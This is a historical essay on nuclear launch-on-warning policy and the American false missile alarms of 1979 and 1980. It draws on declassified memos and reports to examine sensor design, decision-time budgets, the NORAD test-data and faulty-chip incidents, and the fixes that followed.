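# Launch on Warning and Nuclear False Alarms: Decisions Made in Minutes and Their Lessons for AI Emergencies

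## How missile warning works and what launch on warning means

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors indicate an enemy attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. The decision rests on satellite and radar readings, and leaders have to make it within minutes because a missile from the other side of the planet arrives in about half an hour. The main alternative is riding out an attack, which means absorbing the first strike and retaliating with whatever survives.

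The United States gained a rudimentary ability to launch on warning in the early 1960s and a better one with the satellites of the early 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group that publishes declassified documents. Soviet planners considered the same option. American command posts received false reports of attack in November 1979 and June 1980, and a Soviet satellite system produced one in September 1983. In January 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm in Russia. None of these alarms led to a launch. How dangerous each one was depends a good deal on how far up the chain of command it went and how many minutes remained.

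Most of the weapons at issue are ballistic missiles, either intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which usually sit in underground silos, or submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). Long-range bombers carry the rest of the arsenal. A ballistic missile is hottest in the first few minutes of flight, while its motors burn, and its warheads coast the rest of the way through space. A distant radar can't detect the missile until it has climbed above the horizon.

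### From a rocket plume to the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the American system in the years of its best-known false alarms. Senators Hart and Goldwater had investigated the June 1980 alarms at the request of the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

According to the senators, the first report comes from satellites whose infrared detectors register the heat of a burning missile motor shortly after launch. The system compares that heat signature with those of earlier Soviet missiles. Other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar, so engineers had to make the system sensitive enough to detect every launch without giving its operators too many irrelevant reports. The senators called this balance a continuing problem.

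Radar should detect the missiles next. Pave Paws, a radar built to find submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs) off the east and west coasts, should pick one up within minutes of launch. Two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of large radars facing north, should detect ICBMs several minutes later. Another radar, PARCS, would pick up the ICBMs near the end of their flight.

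In 1980, warning data went to four command posts. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, assessed whether an attack was under way. Strategic Air Command in Nebraska ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The other two posts were the Pentagon's command center and its alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four posts. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the other posts. Those posts could check a NORAD report of submarine-launched missiles against direct sensor data. They received the northern radars' findings only through NORAD, though they still had direct data from the satellites.

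The United States deliberately uses both infrared satellites and radar. Under a principle that American officers call dual phenomenology, two sensors that rely on different physics should both report an attack before officers believe it. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, cites the official wording, which requires "two independent information sources using different physical principles". In October 1960, for example, a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. Infrared satellites would not have confirmed that report, because they detect rocket plumes and the moon has none.

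The rule's strength depends on the sensors being independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two sensors gives a false report in one hour out of every thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in a million hours. Now suppose that once in ten thousand hours a single fault, say in a computer that handles both streams of data, makes both sensors appear to report an attack. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It makes the combined false alarm about a hundred times as likely, and improving either sensor would barely change that. In a report published by the National Security Archive, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas called the chance of matching false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal". That is a fair description of two sensors failing separately, but it leaves out faults in the systems that carry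 data from the sensors to the screen.

Machines did not decide what a report meant. When the data suggested a threat, or were merely ambiguous, officers at the four posts began a formal conference, and Hart and Goldwater describe three levels:

- **Missile Display Conference.** Duty officers at the command posts compared and evaluated the data. These calls were routine, and a change in the position of a sensor could prompt one. The call ended when the commander of NORAD judged whether there was a threat to North America.
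- **Threat Assessment Conference.** If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, more senior people joined, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer. They tried to establish the nature of the threat and could direct first steps to protect the forces.
- **Missile Attack Conference.** If the threat persisted, all senior personnel joined, including the president. Nobody had ever convened one when the senators reported in October 1980.

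The protective steps at the middle level are mostly reversible precautions. A bomber crew that has started its engines can shut them down again.

The arrangement has loosened since then. Chambers and colleagues describe many types of conference, which any senior official may call, though only the most serious situations bring in the president. But *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reported that key advisers were often not notified in time, both in exercises and in real incidents involving North Korea and other countries. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command, the headquarters that now directs the nuclear forces. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for Minuteman, the main American ICBM, became one of the most persistent critics of launch on warning.

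On such a call, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a satchel that holds the war plans. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's consent, not even the defense secretary's. Once the president has chosen, staff in the Pentagon's war room ask for a code that confirms the speaker is the president. They then send the crews a message shorter than a tweet, which names the war plan and the starting time and includes a code to unlock the weapons. The crews launch if another code in the message matches one in their safe. Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies writes in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that nobody can countermand the order if the warning turns out to be false.

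### The time budget

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia. Blair puts the flight time of a missile from a submarine on forward patrol at 15 minutes. The leader's decision window is what remains of the flight time after subtracting the time needed for detection, assessment and sending orders.

Leaders have at most as much time to decide as the sensors give them. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) lists the warning times that successive systems provided: about 15 minutes from BMEWS, 25 to 30 minutes from the infrared satellites, and three to seven minutes from the 474N system, an early radar network for detecting submarine missiles.

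The later steps take minutes too. Warning crews must give a first assessment within three minutes of the first sensor reports, by Blair's account, and in some high-threat situations the president's briefing may shrink to 30 seconds. A launch order takes a couple of minutes to send. Minuteman crews need just over a minute to complete their checklist, and up to 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the president's order. Subtracting these times gives a rough estimate of the time left to decide.

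| Minutes | ICBM attack, acting on satellites alone | ICBM attack, waiting for BMEWS | SLBM attack from a forward submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before impact (National Security Archive; Blair for the SLBM) | 25 to 30 | about 15 | just under 15 |
| First assessment (Blair) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shortest briefing (Blair) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| From order to launch (Blair) | up to 5 | up to 5 | up to 5 |
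| Left for the decision | about 16 to 21 | about 6 | about 6 |

The figures come from different decades, so the bottom row is approximate. It also leaves out the time needed to find and wake the president and connect the call.

Still, the budget helps explain why published estimates of the decision window differ by a factor of ten. At a meeting of government arms control advisers in the early 1970s, a naval officer, Commander James Martin, said there were about 20 minutes in which the president might decide to launch on warning. Robert Gates, who served on the White House national security staff and later became defense secretary, put the president's time at three to seven minutes in his account of the 1979 alarm. Blair's figure is six minutes or less in some high-threat situations, and The Japan Times (2017) reported that he put the upper limit at ten minutes for a large Russian ICBM attack.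 Lewis estimates that the president would have two to three minutes at best.

Martin's 20 minutes fits the first column, in which everyone acts on the satellites' report. The shorter estimates look more like the other two columns, in which either commanders wait for the northern radars or submarines fire from close range. Lewis gives a similar explanation for the lost time, saying that much of the half hour is spent determining that an attack is under way and is not a false alarm.

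Dual phenomenology makes a false alarm less likely, but waiting for the second sensor can take 10 to 15 minutes from the person who has to decide. The real gap may have been shorter, since Hart and Goldwater put BMEWS detection only "several minutes" behind Pave Paws. Even so, no version of the system allows both full confirmation and an unhurried decision.

Sources disagree even about how long the mechanical steps take. The McDonnell Douglas analysts allowed 11 minutes for launch crews to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order, plus four more to decode messages and transmit the launch command. Subtracting those 15 minutes would leave a president who waited for BMEWS no time to decide. Blair told the National Security Archive that this was wrong for the early 1970s, when Minuteman crews needed three minutes at most, and that the longer figure may have been a standard of the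 late 1960s. The research institute RAND estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. If the missiles have to be well clear of their silos before the enemy warheads arrive, seven minutes is the safer number to subtract, and the windows in the table shrink by another two minutes. Soviet missiles could launch about as quickly. American intelligence told President Carter that up to 70 percent of the Soviet ICBM force could be ready to launch in about three minutes.

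Officials have disagreed for decades about whether warning of an attack leaves enough time to launch. In 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted the value of firing missiles on 15 minutes of radar warning. A year later, the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess the warning, convene the president and his advisers, send the order, and launch the alert bombers and many of the missiles. Burr (2001), in *Launch on Warning*, questioned whether the liquid-fueled Atlas missiles of the day could have launched in time. Solid-fuel Minuteman missiles, which can launch within seconds once the crew has completed its launch procedures, made the claim more plausible.

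Launch on warning would still have failed against submarines close to the coast. A Pentagon report of mid-1981 examined an attack on American forces that were already on high alert. In its scenario, the first strikes on command and communications systems came 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. That was too little time to assess the attack, decide on a response and send orders, whatever equipment and procedures were used.

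### Why silos create the deadline

A president does not have to respond to a missile attack before the missiles land. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always decline to launch and keep gathering information. The deadline exists because the attack could destroy some weapons before they are launched, particularly missiles in silos, which cannot move and whose locations the enemy knows. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off if the warning is long enough.

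This worry grew in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union began to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile. The Heritage Foundation's *Insuring Survivability* (1980) quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown as expecting that within a year or two, a relatively small part of the Soviet ICBM force could put most American silos at risk. By then, one version of the Soviet SS-18 missile carried ten warheads. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, 200 such missiles are enough for 1,000 silos, about the size of the Minuteman force.

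Launching on warning would get the missiles out of their silos before incoming warheads, however accurate, could destroy them. It also leaves the president with a "use or lose" choice between launching the missiles now and probably never being able to launch them. People have long disagreed about whether the gain in deterrence justifies that pressure.

Unlike a bomber, a missile cannot be recalled after launch. In 1958 President Eisenhower approved Positive Control, a scheme under which bombers could take off on a warning, fly to holding points near the Arctic and wait there for an order to attack or return. Burr notes that no such arrangement was possible for ICBMs. The planners of 1960 thought it questionable that American doctrine would ever allow the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the basis of a warning system alone. President Reagan's directive on nuclear policy required bombers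 to be ready to take off on warning, but barred the United States from relying on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner".

### Three postures and their confusing names

Planners distinguish two kinds of warning. Strategic warning is intelligence that an enemy is preparing to attack, and a country that attacks in response to it is striking first. Launch on warning depends on tactical warning, which means that sensors have detected an attack already on its way.

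The term "launch under attack" is defined less consistently. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as carrying out the war plan "subsequent to tactical warning" of a nuclear attack and "prior to first impact". The National Security Archive points out that they defined launch on warning the same way. Blair found that the military used the term more narrowly. Some top commanders held advance instructions for using nuclear weapons, which required them to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for massive destruction. Strategic Air Command called that delayed response launch under attack. Burr uses the term for an even later launch, permissible only after confirmation that nuclear weapons have detonated. Chambers and colleagues avoided both terms and used "employ before destruction" instead.

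The difference matters for false alarms. A government that waits for confirmed explosions before launching is much less likely to go to war over a faulty computer, because a computer fault can't cause an explosion. A government that needs only tactical warning lacks this protection and has to rely on its sensors and officers. Launch under attack, as the Joint Chiefs define it, requires only tactical warning.

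Riding out an attack was the official premise of American policy for much of the Cold War. But General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces whom Blair quotes, recalled that "at the operational level it was never accepted". Procedures and exercises pushed the president toward launching before the first warhead arrived, a pressure that officers and analysts call "jamming". On October 1, 1979, launch under attack, in the Joint Chiefs' sense, formally became part of the American war plan, as an option for Minuteman missiles only. Less than six weeks later, NORAD's screens falsely showed a massive Soviet attack.

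## November 1979: a simulated attack on live warning screens

On October 3, 1979, two days after launch under attack entered the American war plan (the SIOP), a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered a missile that did not exist. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and put him on a Threat Assessment Conference. Odom (1979) described the call that day in a memo to Brzezinski, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. One of three West Coast radars had indicated, with "high confidence", that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

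Strictly speaking, the duty officer at the Pentagon should then have started a more urgent call, known as NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Defense Secretary Harold Brown and General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom added that the White House switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and the president instantly. But they would have had only uncertain data, and Odom thought nobody could have made a confident decision on it.

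Two days later, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported no sign of a malfunction and thought the cause of the track might never be known. Investigators had considered a Soviet object falling out of orbit, but that had come to seem less likely, and the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. A year later, Hart and Goldwater nevertheless gave a similar explanation, saying the radar had picked up a rocket body in low orbit that was about to fall back to Earth. Congress's auditors repeated this explanation in GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

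The same thing had happened a few weeks before, when the PARCS radar reported a track with high confidence. Odom remarked that the report was accurate, since the radar was tracking a decaying space object. "High confidence" in such a report meant that the equipment was working and had detected something, not necessarily a missile.

The duty officer was right to wait, but a second radar is a weaker check than a satellite. A falling rocket body is a solid object, so another radar with a view of it might also have tracked it and appeared to confirm an attack, while an infrared satellite would not have. By 1981 a Pave Paws radar in California had replaced the old Mount Hebo radar. GAO warned that such false launch reports could still recur, because nobody can build a system that covers every exception.

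### How test data reached the live display

The radar at Mount Hebo had tracked a real object, but five weeks later NORAD's computers displayed an attack that did not correspond to any real object.

NORAD was replacing the computers in Cheyenne Mountain with a system called 427M, which was years late. GAO counted 84 computers and over ten million software instructions in it. The auditors blamed the delays on divided management and on a decision to make NORAD use standard Pentagon computers that were inadequate for its work. One part of 427M, the Communication System Segment, handled all messages to and from the sensors and the other command posts. It ran on two computers, one processing live data and the other on standby.

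NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing new software. Its officers later told Senator Hart that the request had failed for "lack of funds", according to the National Security Archive. Engineers therefore tested software on the same system that was used to watch for missiles.

The most detailed account of the morning of November 9 is a conference talk from 2023, USENIX's *Epic Incidents of History*, published by an association of computing professionals. It gives the following chain of events:

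1. Officers preparing for a test later that day tried to feed a reel of simulated data into the communications computers through a device called the message generator recorder. This had been a regular procedure since 1978. The data carried a tag marking it as a test. The device and the computers failed to connect properly.
2. The officers tried another reel, which had no such tag. They had used it before, to show that untagged data would override tagged data. The equipment behaved ambiguously, and they believed that it was still disconnected.
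3. A circuit carrying satellite data through Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado briefly faltered. The message generator happened to be connected to a backup line.
4. The last signal from Buckley had been number 001, and the simulated attack began with 002. The fake data therefore looked like the next item in the real sequence.

The device then transmitted, although there is no evidence that anyone started it by hand.

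This chain would explain how two minor faults and a coincidence of numbering could defeat the usual safeguards, but NORAD's investigators couldn't confirm how the device had failed. They worked for four months as a board similar to those that investigate aircraft accidents, and ran a last test on February 14, 1980. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff that the "precise mode of failure" of the message generator recorder "could not be replicated". He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

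Newspapers at the time, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into a computer by mistake. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) still says that a technician inserted a training tape. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" version a distortion, because the simulation was meant to test the 427M computers and then inexplicably reached the regular warning display. If the conference account is right, officers did load an untagged reel, but they did so on purpose and thought the device was disconnected.

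The two versions call for different fixes. Clearer labels and better training would address a technician picking up the wrong reel, but labels would have done little about an unexplained connection between test equipment and the live screens.

### What the officers saw and did

The simulation looked like a full-scale war. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The USENIX talk gives the number of incoming missiles as 1,400, which is compatible if that figure counts ICBMs or the whole attack. The system automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false, so they began the procedures for a mass attack.

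The best official record of what followed is in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, a set of White House papers containing the explanation that Brown wrote for Carter. The Air Force Historical Foundation has published a short anniversary note with some further timings. Together with the conference talk, they give this sequence:

| Time after the alarm began | Event | Source |
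|---|---|---|
| 0 | A mass attack appears on the screens | Brown |
| Under 1 minute | Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon notice anomalies | Brown |
| About 1 minute | NORAD's own staff notice inconsistencies | Brown |
| About 1 minute | The Threat Assessment Conference begins | USENIX |
| 3 minutes | The test data stops | Air Force Historical Foundation |
| Under 6 minutes | The conference judges the threat spurious | Brown |
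| 8 minutes | NORAD declares its confidence that no attack is under way | Air Force Historical Foundation |

When the officers compared the display with the sensors, they found obvious discrepancies. The infrared satellites and their data links were working normally but showed none of the launches that appeared on NORAD's screen. The radars were also working and had detected no submarine-launched missiles. According to the USENIX talk, the simulated data also did not match the actual time of day.

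Brown said the officers doubted the warning quickly largely because direct lines ran from the sensors to the other command posts. If all the sensor data had gone through NORAD's computers first, the officers might have had little besides telephone reports from the radar crews to check the display against.

Ten NORAD fighters took off anyway, as did the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war. It left Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington, without Carter or Brown on board. By the USENIX account, the order was only to prepare planes for launch, and some took off because of patchy communications. Officials said little about when the fighters left. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), diplomats told NATO allies that a few air defense planes without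 nuclear weapons had taken off "because of an alert prior to that time". According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these incidents, objected that there had been no earlier alert. The phrase may only mean that the planes left before the six minutes were up.

Later histories leave it less clear whether the nuclear forces reacted. Wright reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews were sent to their planes, and Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Brown told Carter that nobody activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any nuclear force to a higher state of alert. Although Brown had reasons to play the episode down, his account is more credible because he was writing to the president in a top-secret memo less than two weeks after the event, and he openly criticized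 the launch of the fighters and the command post. The later writers may have carried over details from June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines. Sources also disagree about Brzezinski's "3 a.m. phone call", which Gates dated to this alarm and Kimball dates to June 1980.

### Six minutes, eight minutes and a missing word

Published accounts also disagree about how long the alarm lasted. Brown put it at less than six minutes from the first alarm, and the State Department gave the allies the same figure. The Air Force Historical Foundation gives eight minutes. The two figures may measure different intervals. Brown counted until the conference rejected the threat, while the foundation counted until NORAD assessed its confidence that there was no attack, a formal step that could have come later. If the figures conflict, Brown's deserves more weight, because the foundation's note is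 only two sentences long and dates the film *WarGames* to 1980, three years too early.

A third version comes from the National Security Archive, which published documents on these alarms in 2020 under a headline stating that NORAD concluded "Attack Was Underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. If that were true, the command responsible for judging the warning would have accepted it as real, and only people elsewhere could have kept the error from reaching the president.

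The headline is very probably a slip. It has the same eight minutes and nearly the same closing words as the foundation's sentence, but in that sentence NORAD was confident that *no* strategic attack was under way. Leaving out "no" would reverse the meaning. The headline also conflicts with Brown's account, in which NORAD's staff had noticed inconsistencies by about the first minute. If NORAD had found that an attack was under way, this should have led to a Missile Attack Conference with the president, but Brown wrote that officials thought one unnecessary.

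The gap between six and eight minutes would matter in a real submarine attack. Suppose sensors give just under 15 minutes' warning, and briefing the president and carrying out the launch take about five and a half. If officers take six minutes to assess the report, the president has about three and a half minutes to decide; if they take eight, the president has about one and a half. Nobody needed those minutes in November 1979, because the satellites and radars plainly contradicted the display. If the fault had been harder to spot, officers might still have been arguing about the data when the time for a decision ran out.

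### Brezhnev's protest

Reports of the alarm reached the press within two days. Defense officials told reporters that the alert seemed "insufficiently urgent" to notify top government or military officials, according to the news report reproduced in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). They presumably meant this to be reassuring, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, took it as an admission.

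On November 13 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, delivered a message from Brezhnev to Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Vance (1979) recorded the visit in his report to Carter that evening, though some later accounts date it to November 14. Brezhnev wrote that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially troubled by reports that neither Carter nor Brown had known of it. He complained that the world could apparently be "on the brink of a precipice" without American leaders knowing. He wanted such errors excluded, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He also pointed out that, whatever the computer had done, people had made the decisions that followed.

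Hart asked the same question about the president when he visited NORAD. According to the National Security Archive, the officers who briefed him said that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. That is a good reason not to wake a president, who could have done little with a report the experts already doubted. But it doesn't fully answer Brezhnev, because fighters and the president's command aircraft had taken off by the time the officers settled the matter, and a foreign government watching them could not have known why.

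It is unclear whether Soviet intelligence noticed the takeoffs, and officials in Washington disagreed about how seriously to take the complaint. NATO ministers were about to decide in mid-December whether to accept new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom called the message the start of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp reply. He noted that the Soviet news agency TASS was already using the same arguments. The State Department was worried enough to brief the allies on the incident before Moscow could exploit it.

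Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought a reply unnecessary. In a State Department (1979) memo of November 16, he warned that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials had become complacent about them. He asked whether the United States wouldn't be concerned if a Soviet false alert had sent a dozen planes into the air. He called the draft reply "gratuitously snotty" and proposed telling Brezhnev that his concern was understandable and that there should indeed be no errors in such matters.

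Odom may have been right about the propaganda, but that did not answer Shulman's question, because a government can publicly exploit a danger that it also fears.

According to the National Security Archive, Vance approved the harsher draft by mistake and disliked it, but did not want to reopen the matter. On December 4 a State Department official handed the reply to a Soviet embassy diplomat. It dismissed Brezhnev's message as "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under "reliable control". Later that month the Soviet embassy answered that Brezhnev's message had come from a "profound and natural concern" and that Moscow had not wanted a polemic.

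### Taking the tests off the live system

Brown drew a mostly comforting lesson for Carter. He wrote that the incident caused him "real concern" and admitted that the 427M system still had bugs. But he also wrote that the separate warning paths had worked and that people had overridden a computer's mistake. Brzezinski wrote in his covering note that the system had been vindicated.

NORAD addressed the immediate cause with a new rule that nobody was to connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it in advance and warning everyone concerned. Brown told Carter that this had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. He also had officials review the procedures for launching fighters and command aircraft.

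Less than four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. The memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe both cases. On March 5, 1980, engineers were testing a new Pave Paws radar on the West Coast, not yet in service. Two simulations ran without trouble, but in the next one the radar's computer treated a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On March 6, during a test of the 427M system, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. One memo attributes the error to the operator, and another to a mistaken instruction from Buckley.

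Each time, NORAD held a Missile Display Conference, the lowest of the three conference levels, and no forces reacted. A general was monitoring both tests. Before the March 6 test, NORAD had given all users 72 hours' notice, and lights in its command center showed that a test was in progress. The new precautions had made false data much less dangerous, because the people receiving it knew what to expect. But false data still got through, which Brown had promised to prevent.

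A more thorough remedy was to move the testing elsewhere. The Pentagon found $16 million for a separate test facility of the kind NORAD had earlier failed to get. It approved the purchase in less than two months, according to Hart and Goldwater, when such approvals normally took 12 to 18. The facility, in Colorado Springs, had no physical or electrical connection to the computers in Cheyenne Mountain, and it began limited operation on September 29, 1980. GAO described it as a functional equivalent of the live system, where engineers could develop and stress-test software without touching the real one. GAO concluded that a false alert like the one on November 9 should not recur.

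NORAD never found out exactly how the simulated attack data reached the live screens. Engineers usually have to understand a fault before they can fix it, but separating the test computer from the live screens works without that understanding. If the two have no connection, a simulated attack cannot reach the screens by any route, including one nobody has thought of.

A separate test facility could not remove every risk from testing. The March 6 exercise involved the satellite station and the command posts themselves, and a test of those links has to use them. For tests like that, NORAD still depended on advance notice and on operators setting switches correctly. The facility also could not protect against a breakdown in the live equipment. Such a breakdown caused the next false attack, in June 1980, almost four months before the facility opened.

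## June 1980: a faulty chip reports missiles that did not exist

The chip that failed in June 1980 was in a communications device at NORAD that put the computers' results into messages and sent them to the other command posts. The device did not detect missiles or calculate where they would land. Hart and Goldwater called it a multiplexer, and Pentagon officials called it a minicomputer. On three days it sent reports of Soviet missiles, sometimes thousands, while the satellites and radars showed no attack.

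### A line test that looked like an attack report

NORAD continuously sent a filler message to the other command posts so that any post that stopped receiving it would know its line had failed. The message had the same format as a real attack report, but it normally carried zeros in the spaces for the numbers of ICBMs and SLBMs.

Routine line checks used the same kind of message as a real warning. There is a case for testing a line this way, but it left only a few digits' difference between a routine check and a report of a massive attack. When an integrated circuit in the device began to fail, it changed some of the zeros in the messages to twos, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. The errors were random, and different command posts received different numbers.

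Investigators identified the circuit as a 74175, a common chip that cost 46 cents and holds four binary digits. In binary, zero is 0000 and two is 0010, so a single wrong bit turns a zero into a two, which may be why the screens showed so many twos. A single wrong bit doesn't explain the 9,000 missiles that one post's screen showed on May 28, or the six that another's showed on June 6. Nine is 1001 and six is 0110, so each would require two wrong bits, and nine doesn't contain the bit that makes a two. Officials never explained either number in their reports to President Carter and the Senate.

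NORAD's officers could not see the false reports. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memo of June 7, Brown told Carter that data reached NORAD's screens by a different route. NORAD also had no display of its outgoing messages. If another post asked about the missiles on its screen, NORAD's officers could truthfully say they saw none, but they could not tell that their own equipment was sending the reports.

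The evidence against the chip was good but incomplete. Engineers from Ford Aerospace and NORAD concluded that it had caused the June alarms, and several laboratories ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason. But Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the circuit fail again in tests, while the senators wrote that NORAD had reproduced the mistake on June 6. These statements can both be true, because on June 6 NORAD was running its whole system as it had been on June 3, and an intermittent fault may not reappear in later tests. The message format would have been a flaw whichever part had failed.

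### Three alarms in ten days

On May 28, Strategic Air Command (SAC) saw 2,020 missiles on its display for six seconds. At nearly the same time, the alternate command post in Maryland saw 9,000 for about as long. Nobody convened a conference or alerted any forces, but NORAD began a technical investigation. NORAD officials told the senators that computers or communications equipment sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, and that nobody had kept records of these errors before June.

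The alarm of June 3 lasted half an hour. The fullest list of times comes from a NORAD talking paper by Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*. Budura's times are three hours later than the senators', which are in Eastern Daylight Time, and the two accounts differ by a minute on when the alarm began. The table below converts Budura's times to Eastern Daylight Time. Where Budura gives no time, the table adds the intervals in Brown's memo to the starting time.

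| Time, June 3 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2:21 a.m. | The Pentagon's command center sees missiles classed as no threat | Budura |
| 2:25 | SAC's display shows two SLBMs, and 18 seconds later many more | Hart and Goldwater, who give 2:26 |
| 2:27 | SAC sends its crews to their aircraft to start engines | Budura |
| Soon after | SAC's display clears; crews shut down engines but stay on board | Hart and Goldwater |
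| 2:31 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs | Department of Defense |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 SLBMs | Department of Defense |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference | Budura |
| About 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false | Budura |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a Threat Assessment Conference | Budura |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off | Budura |
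| About 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack | Budura |
| 2:57 | The conference ends | Budura |
| 2:58 | SAC ends its alert | Department of Defense |

The most important disagreement is about the first two minutes. Hart and Goldwater wrote that SAC telephoned NORAD about the display and learned that NORAD had no indication of any launch. They mention this call before the order to the crews, but neither Brown nor Budura recorded it. If the call did come first, SAC started its bombers' engines after NORAD, the command responsible for judging attacks, had reported no sign of one.

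Brown's memo also omits that SAC's display cleared and the crews shut down their engines, so the alarm seems to build without a break. The senators include that pause, and according to a Pentagon fact sheet that Carter saw on June 5, SAC's commander ordered the shutdown.

Accounts also differ on when the Pacific Command's plane took off. The senators say it left after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat, while Budura puts the takeoff about three minutes before NORAD's formal report. Either way, NORAD had already judged the data false. The plane stayed in the air for several hours, according to the National Security Archive. The president's emergency command post at Andrews Air Force Base, which had flown in November, only taxied into position this time. By then the Pentagon's display no longer showed the submarine missiles, and an officer told the crew to hold.

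The missile forces' response is less certain. The New York Times reported that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert and that submarine crews had been informed. The Pentagon's papers for Carter mention neither, and its summary for Congress stated that the overall defense posture had not changed.

The June 6 alarm was shorter. The senators put the first false display at 3:38 p.m. Budura's paper gives 19:49, which would be 3:49 p.m. if Budura had switched to Greenwich time, or 4:49 p.m. if the paper's times were still three hours ahead. The intervals between events are clearer. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, and within seconds the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the alternate post's showed 2,020. After two minutes, SAC again sounded the alarm for its crews, and the Pentagon convened a Missile Display Conference. A minute and a half later, NORAD formally reported that there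 was no attack. The conference ended four minutes after the first display, but false numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC ended its alert in the 17th minute.

### Engines running in two minutes

SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews at any sign of a missile attack. On June 3 the officer sounded an alarm called the Fast Klaxon, and every alert crew went to its aircraft, started the engines and waited for orders.

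The bombers had to react so quickly because they were on the ground. In *False Missile Alerts*, a second memo to Carter, Brown (1980) pointed out that in the 1950s and 1960s SAC had kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, where an attack on their bases could not destroy them. By 1980 the Pentagon instead trusted its warning system to give bombers on the ground time to escape. Brown wrote that their alert status therefore had to rise on any warning, however unlikely the warning might look afterward. He considered starting engines now and then a much milder measure than flying armed bombers around the clock.

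The first false report on June 3 was of submarine-launched missiles. If it had been true, bomber crews who waited several minutes for a thorough assessment might not have escaped their bases in time. Starting the engines was also reversible, and the senators called it a prudent precaution. They stressed that sending crews to their bombers does not automatically lead to sending the bombers to their targets.

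A basic check, however, would have taken very little time. The command posts' displays showed the sensor readings on the same boards as the computer's output. Brown wrote that the duty officers were aware "from the beginning" that this was probably a false alarm, because the sensor readings were missing. In the second memo, he estimated that officers took two to three minutes to recognize this. Even on that estimate, they saw the mistake at about the time the engines were starting. The controller may have had good reason to act before NORAD finished its assessment, but SAC's instructions did not require even a look at the sensor readings first.

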